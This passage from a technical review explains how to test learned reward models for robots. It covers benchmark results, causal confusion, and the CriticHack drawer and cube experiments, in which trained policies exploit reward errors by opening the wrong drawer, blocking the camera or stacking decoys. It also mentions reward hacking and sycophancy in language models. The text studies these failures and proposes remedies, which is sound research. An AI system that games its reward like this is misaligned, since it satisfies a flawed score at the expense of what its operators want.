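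A control "model" ignores the video and reports only the elapsed time. The table compares it with five of the evaluators. VLAC-Cut is a specialised model whose training included failures and recoveries. GPT-6.1 Sol is a general model that estimated completion for a whole sequence of frames. The last column shows how well final scores ranked attempts at the same task, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

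| Evaluator | Value-order correlation | F1 for setbacks | Ranking of whole attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.072 | 0.314 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.214 | 0.473 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.240 | 0.271 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.272 | 0.261 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.366 | 0.695 |

The clock has a perfect VOC but detects no setbacks, so a high VOC is not evidence that a model uses any information from the scene. RoboReward-4B also has a high VOC but detected only 4% of setbacks, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

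The setback scores also depend on how the benchmark defines a setback. About half of the 1,702 setbacks occur when an attempt fails and the labelling software withdraws the temporary credit it gave while the robot was trying. A model that gave no credit for trying would miss these setbacks without making an obvious mistake. Another 41% follow a dropped object or a failed release. In only 66 setbacks, from seven recorded attempts, did the robot lose something it had achieved. Robometer detected 55% of those and RoboReward none, but seven attempts are too few for a firm comparison.

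### Good at ranking attempts, poor at crediting moments

The final scores were much more useful. Liang, Lin and colleagues ranked all the attempts by each model's final score and kept the top tenth. All of Robometer's selection and 93% of RoboReward's were complete successes, compared with 47% of a random selection. When they used GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the best attempt at each task, it chose the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with the 44% expected from random choice.

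VLAC-Cut was the best specialised model at detecting setbacks from a single camera, but it gave half of the failed attempts in the action and constraint suites a final score typical of a success. Robometer did this for 9% of them.

Broken constraints were the hardest errors for moment-by-moment scoring. A cup put in the wrong place, unlike a dropped cup, looks like progress unless the model compares the destination with the instruction. Passing too close to an espresso machine is a similar error. The general models predicted a setback after a wrong placement hardly more often than they did elsewhere. Robometer did better, but no specialised model detected more than half of these setbacks.

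Whether a reward needs accurate scores for individual frames depends on its use. Choosing good recordings, or making synthetic rankings for DPO, only requires the reward to put whole attempts in the right order. A robot that practises on a reward for every frame also needs the individual scores to be right.

### When the camera misses the decisive moment

About a third of the videos in RRM-Bench-1K show only part of the evidence needed to judge the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues compared these with clear views of the same attempts and found that 24 of 26 evaluators were less accurate with the poorer view. The evaluators also made many errors with clear views, so poor visibility explains only part of their failures. This supports Tian, Wu and Bajcsy's reply to the objection about missing information.

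No evaluator in the study could report that a video didn't show enough to judge the attempt. In one case, a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera's video, but 0.04 from the wrist camera's, which did not show the opener going in. A robot trained on the second score would be trained to treat a successful attempt as a failure.

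The prompt partly explains this result for the general models. When shown two frames, they had to choose between progress and setback. On 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general models chose "progress" for more than half of the changes. When asked to score the whole sequence, they kept their scores almost constant, which is reasonable given no evidence. A prompt that allowed "cannot tell" might have produced better results. The specialised models return a score whatever the camera shows, so they would need a new output for this.

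Adding cameras is a more immediate remedy. All four versions of Robo-Dopamine improved when given the other views of the same attempt. With three synchronised cameras, they did better on a poor view plus the other two than on a clear view alone.

### Checking a reward fitted to one user

A reward such as RAPL's is trained on one person's wishes about one task, so that person is the only relevant judge of it. RoboArena's scores come from other people with other priorities. RRM-Bench-1K can't test such a reward either, because it is designed for models that can take a new task and instruction.

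The most suitable check is the reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons by the same owner, which the published RAPL experiments did not include. Twenty more ranked triplets would provide 60 comparisons and take less than an hour to collect at the rate Tian and colleagues report. If the reward got 75% of them right, the margin of error would be at least plus or minus 11 percentage points. That would be precise enough to distinguish a useful reward from guessing, but not to compare two similar rewards.

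Testing the reward on held-out comparisons, separately from the fine-tuning, could help explain why RAPL did worse with the fork than with the cup in the hardware tests. The reward may have ranked the robot's handling of the fork incorrectly, or DPO may have failed to learn from correct rankings.

The owner could choose some of the test pairs the same way as in RRM-Bench-1K's suites. For the bag of chips, the two videos in a pair might show the same approach and lift, but with the gripper holding the edge of the bag in one and the middle in the other. A reward that had learned the direction of approach instead of the grip would do no better than chance on such pairs, even if it did well on randomly chosen ones.

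Tian and colleagues could compute Spearman's correlation with the true reward only in simulation, because a real person's is unknown. They did not report VOC. It would have been little help in testing preferences such as where to hold a bag, because steady progress can follow either a good grip or a bad one.

The RAPL paper does not report EPIC either. EPIC could be used only in simulation, and even there it would need some adaptation, because it assumes that a step always earns the same reward, whereas RAPL's reward for a frame depends on how optimal transport matches the rest of the video. It would be simpler to compare RAPL's total rewards with the true totals over many varied attempts, which would show whether RAPL ever ranks a careless attempt above a careful one.

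## Testing a reward by training a policy on it

Recorded videos show how earlier policies or people behaved. A policy in training moves towards whatever behaviour the learned reward scores highest, which the recordings may rarely or never contain. A learned reward can therefore pass every check on recorded data and still train a robot badly.

### Why a small prediction error is not enough

*Regret* is the true reward a robot loses by training on a learned reward instead of the true one. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) found that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation, according to the summary in *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

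Suppose a reward for the table-clearing robot scores 99% of the recorded videos correctly. In the other 1%, the robot holds a box in front of the camera, so the table looks empty and the score is 1 too high. The error across all the videos averages only 0.01, but if the robot learns to block the camera every time, the average error rises to 1.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on errors of this kind. They wrote about language models, but the argument also works for robots:

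error in the policy's average reward ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the reward's training data)

The coverage coefficient C compares how often the policy does something with how often the training data contain it. It is the square root of the average squared ratio between these two frequencies, taken over the training data. In the example, camera-blocking goes from 1% to 100%, a ratio of 100, and everything else drops to 0, so C is √(0.01 × 100²) = 10. The square root of the mean squared error is 0.1, so the limit is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which equals the actual error. A policy that matched the recorded behaviour would have a C of 1 and a limit of 0.1. The formula gives no limit for behaviour that the data never contain.

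In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit on regret itself. To keep that limit small, the labelled data must cover the behaviour of policies trained on the learned reward, the true reward, or any blend of the two. Typical behaviour is a poor place to look for the errors, since in the example a person who labels 100 random videos has a 37% chance of seeing no blocked camera. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead label outputs that a model might produce after training on the flawed reward or a similar one. In tests on clinical notes and on flattery by a language model, correcting the reward with these labels reduced reward hacking, while using labels on the original model's outputs did not.

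Another approach is to refit the reward as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this without new labels by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the policy's current behaviour. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but reweighting can't add kinds of behaviour that are missing from the old examples.

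### Causal confusion in simulated tasks

One source of such errors is *causal confusion*, in which a reward network relies on something that accompanied good behaviour in the training data but was not the reason for it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of it in rewards learned from preferences. The study used three simulated tasks: an arm that reaches for a point, a robot that feeds a person with a spoon, and a robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm. A program with access to the true reward labelled 52,326 pairs of attempts per task. The networks received positions, angles and similar readings, not images.

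In the table, the first number in each pair is for a policy trained on the learned reward, and the second is for one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Learned reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 45 / 3 | −43 / −6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 17 / 10 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

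Each policy trained on the learned reward collected more of it than the competent policy did, so the reinforcement learning worked and the fault was in the reward. In the reaching task, faster joint movement correlated slightly with higher reward in the training data, so the arm folded up and spun at speeds not found in the data. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant *distractor features* from the input, performance improved drastically.

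That did not help with feeding, where the error involved a relevant feature. In most training attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to give more reward as the spoon moved backwards rather than as it got closer to the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth, towards the back of the person's head.

Noise in the preferences made the policies much worse, but with two of the four kinds of noise tested, the reward's accuracy on new pairs was at least as high as with perfect labels. When EPIC distance was measured on the reward's training data, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels, but they were further away when it was measured on the behaviour that appeared during policy training.

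Missing information was just as harmful. When the learned feeding reward had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99% success, even though it couldn't observe the food. So a policy can sometimes succeed without information that its reward needs. This matters for video, where a hand or a drawer may hide the result.

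Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for behaving unlike the reward's training data. Performance got even worse, because the policy exploited errors in the network that calculated the penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) had better results with a penalty for differing from a trusted starting policy in both the situations reached and the actions taken. This penalty raised the true reward in every environment tested, whereas a penalty on actions alone was hard to tune.

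### Choosing better comparisons, or asking for reasons

Some later remedies change what people are asked. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, used small grid worlds with misleading clues. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In the recordings the agent stops at the goal, so the reward network may learn to reward still water anywhere. Their method picks the attempts whose ranking should most reduce the network's uncertainty and sorts them into one complete order. Policies trained on the resulting rewards had the highest average return in five of six tasks, but the statistical evidence was modest, with only five runs each.

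In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add a short reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the embedding space. The method then splits each attempt's embedding into a part along that direction and a remainder, and calculates a reward from each part. Training makes the first part account for the preference. In the stricter version, it also pushes the remainders of the two compared attempts towards equal rewards.

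In the main test, a robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. A reward learned from images using ordinary preferences ranked 83% of new pairs correctly, but only 17% after the colours were swapped, far worse than guessing. Training on four related tasks raised this to 53%, partly because the larger cube was blue in two of them. Adding reasons for the preferences raised it to 96%. In a version that used simulator readings, policies trained on rewards learned with reasons also succeeded more often.

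All these tests took place in simulation, and a program supplied the reasons. Real people may give vague reasons or leave out the one that matters, but they may not need to give many. In the version with simulator readings, a reward trained with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs was 78% accurate on swapped colours, compared with 54% for an ordinary reward.

### CriticHack: success and wrong-drawer failures rise together

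Reward hacking is easy to notice when the policy never completes the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward from a vision-language model rose during training, but the robot never completed its task. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues found a case that checking the success rate would miss.

Their robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. They started with a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations, then trained it further in simulation. The reward was Robometer's estimate, at the end of each attempt, of whether the task was complete. Each run used 5,040 attempts, and the simulator recorded which drawers had moved. A *wrong-drawer failure* is an attempt in which the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out and did not complete the task.

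The table shows changes in percentage points, measured on 512 test attempts per policy. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-drawer failures in 14.1%.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

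The last row is the control, which used the same starting policy, algorithm and amount of practice. Its 1.6-point rise in wrong-drawer failures is within the margin of error, so the extra failures under the other rewards came from the rewards themselves. All five Robometer runs had these extra failures.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) defines reward hacking as a fall in true reward below that of the starting policy. If the true reward is the success rate, the Robometer runs aren't reward hacking, because the success rate rose. They would be if the true reward reflected the preferences of an owner who considers a wrongly opened drawer worse than a failed attempt.

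### How a good average hid a bad ranking

Robometer had also passed a standard check on recorded attempts by the starting policy, with an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.850. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so a perfect score is 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

Of the 424 failures in those attempts, 72 were wrong-drawer failures and 352 were others, mostly attempts that made little progress. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 for successes against the others but only 0.539 for successes against wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure is the weighted average:

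(72 / 424) × 0.539 + (352 / 424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had scored above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Robometer's scores hardly depended on which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher. An unrelated instruction about picking up a cup brought all the scores close to zero, so the scores did depend on the type of task.

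### Which outcomes become more frequent

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula from which DPO is derived:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

As before, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a smaller β lets the policy move further from where it started. Here is an invented example with three outcomes.

| | Success | Wrong drawer | Little progress |
|---|---|---|---|
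| Learned reward | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Old probability | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| New probability, β = 0.4 | 46% | 18% | 36% |
| New probability, β = 0.1 | 84% | 15% | 1% |

The wrong-drawer outcome becomes more frequent even though it scores lower than success, because probability shifts to it from attempts that score even lower. An outcome becomes more frequent when its exp(reward / β) is larger than Z, the average of exp(reward / β) over the old policy's attempts. If β is large, exp(reward / β) is close to 1 + reward / β, and the condition becomes that the outcome's reward is above average. The average reward here is 0.27, so both success and the wrong-drawer outcome become more frequent.

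Swapping the two highest rewards gives the wrong drawer 0.7 and success 0.6. With β at 0.4, the success rate still rises, to 38%. With β at 0.05, it falls back to 21%, and the other 79% of attempts end at the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues saw this more familiar kind of reward hacking when they trained a simpler policy that could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

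With the full policy, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so the rule predicts that both outcomes will become more common. The rule is only approximate for full training because it accounts only for reweighting behaviour that the starting policy already shows, and training can also create new behaviour. Over eight Robometer runs, it predicted an average rise of 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, and the measured rise was 10.2 points.

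### Predictions made before training

An explanation made after seeing the result is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, so Luo and colleagues made predictions for a second task. In this task, a robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so more decoy stacks usually meant fewer target stacks, not fewer failures. The scores to compare were therefore those of decoy stacks and target stacks. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of two positions, whichever cube it was. The rule therefore predicted more decoy stacks when the decoy was in the second position and fewer when the cubes were swapped.

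Both predictions were correct. With the decoy in the second position, training on Robometer raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on the true outcome removed them. With the cubes swapped, training on Robometer also removed decoy stacks. A third prediction, for a mix of near-red and blue decoys, was correct too. Across both tasks, the rule predicted the right direction in all nine sets of full training runs, and the researchers had recorded seven of those predictions in advance.

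They then ran the drawer policies on a physical Franka arm without further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and each trained row combines three training runs.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on re-rendered Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

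The wrong-drawer failure rates of the Robometer and true-completion policies differ by 14 points (95% interval about 4 to 25). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size on hardware is uncertain.

### Putting the other objects back

The last row of the table comes from a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the software restores the scene at each of the eight frames that Robometer scores, but returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position. It then re-renders the images and gives them to Robometer. A robot that opened the upper drawer now appears beside an unchanged cabinet. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

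In simulation, training on this reward raised success at the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, almost the same as training on true completion. In the stacking test where Robometer had failed, training on this reward raised success from 19% to 82% and eliminated decoy stacks. Rendering the scene again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

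A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved more than a millimetre, failed on the drawer task. The starting policy also moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on this rule reduced successes to about 25 of 512 attempts.

The repair requires a simulator that can restore every object's position, so it can't be used for a robot that learns on real hardware. It also works only if the instruction names every object that matters. If the robot knocks over an espresso machine while clearing cups, re-rendering puts the machine upright before Robometer scores the scene, so the reward can't reflect the accident. The repair also doesn't fix errors with the right object, such as putting the correct cup in the wrong place.

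Optimising more gently only slowed the growth in wrong-drawer failures. A small classifier trained on 384 attempts with known outcomes worked better. In a separate drawer layout, training the policy on the classifier's output raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave no detectable further benefit.

### An order for the tests

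These results suggest testing a reward in order of cost, and comparing it with the true outcome each time.

1. **Recorded attempts.** Run the policy that will be trained, label what happened, and score the videos. Measure accuracy separately for each kind of failure, and compare each kind's average score with that of the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts for this, few enough for a person to label by watching the videos.
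2. **Limited selection.** For each starting position, record several attempts and keep the one with the highest learned reward. Count the outcomes, and compare them with those from choosing at random and from choosing by the true outcome.
3. **Full training.** Train several policies on the learned reward and several on the true outcome, with the same starting policy, algorithm and amount of practice. Count every kind of failure, not only the successes.

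Picking the highest-scoring of a few attempts can substitute for mild training because both make high-scoring behaviour more frequent, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains. In the invented drawer example, choosing the best of four attempts raises success from 20% to 59% and wrong-drawer failures from 10% to 17%. If the reward instead scores wrong-drawer failures above successes, choosing the best of four gives 42% success, but choosing the best of sixteen gives only 18%. Trying several group sizes can therefore reveal a reward that fails under stronger selection.

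Selecting the best of *n* attempts can move a policy only a limited distance from where it started. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) gives the KL divergence as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.8 for sixteen attempts and grows slowly after that. Selection also can't produce behaviour that the starting policy never shows. If the policy never spins its arm, only full training will reveal that spinning earns a high reward.

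Training on the true outcome, as a control, helps to explain a failure in full training. *SOLE-R1* (2026) separates reward hacking, where the reward model reports success but the robot fails, from cases where both reported and true success are low. In those cases, the reward may be too flat or noisy to learn from. If the control also fails, the cause may instead be the algorithm, the starting policy or too little practice.

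For a personal preference, such as how to hold a bag of chips, no simulator signal can serve as the control, so the owner has to judge the attempts. Tian and colleagues included such a comparison in their hardware tests of RAPL, using a policy fine-tuned directly on 100 human labels. Labelling every attempt in a training run like Luo and colleagues' would take 5,040 judgements, so the owner of a physical robot may have to use a shorter control run.
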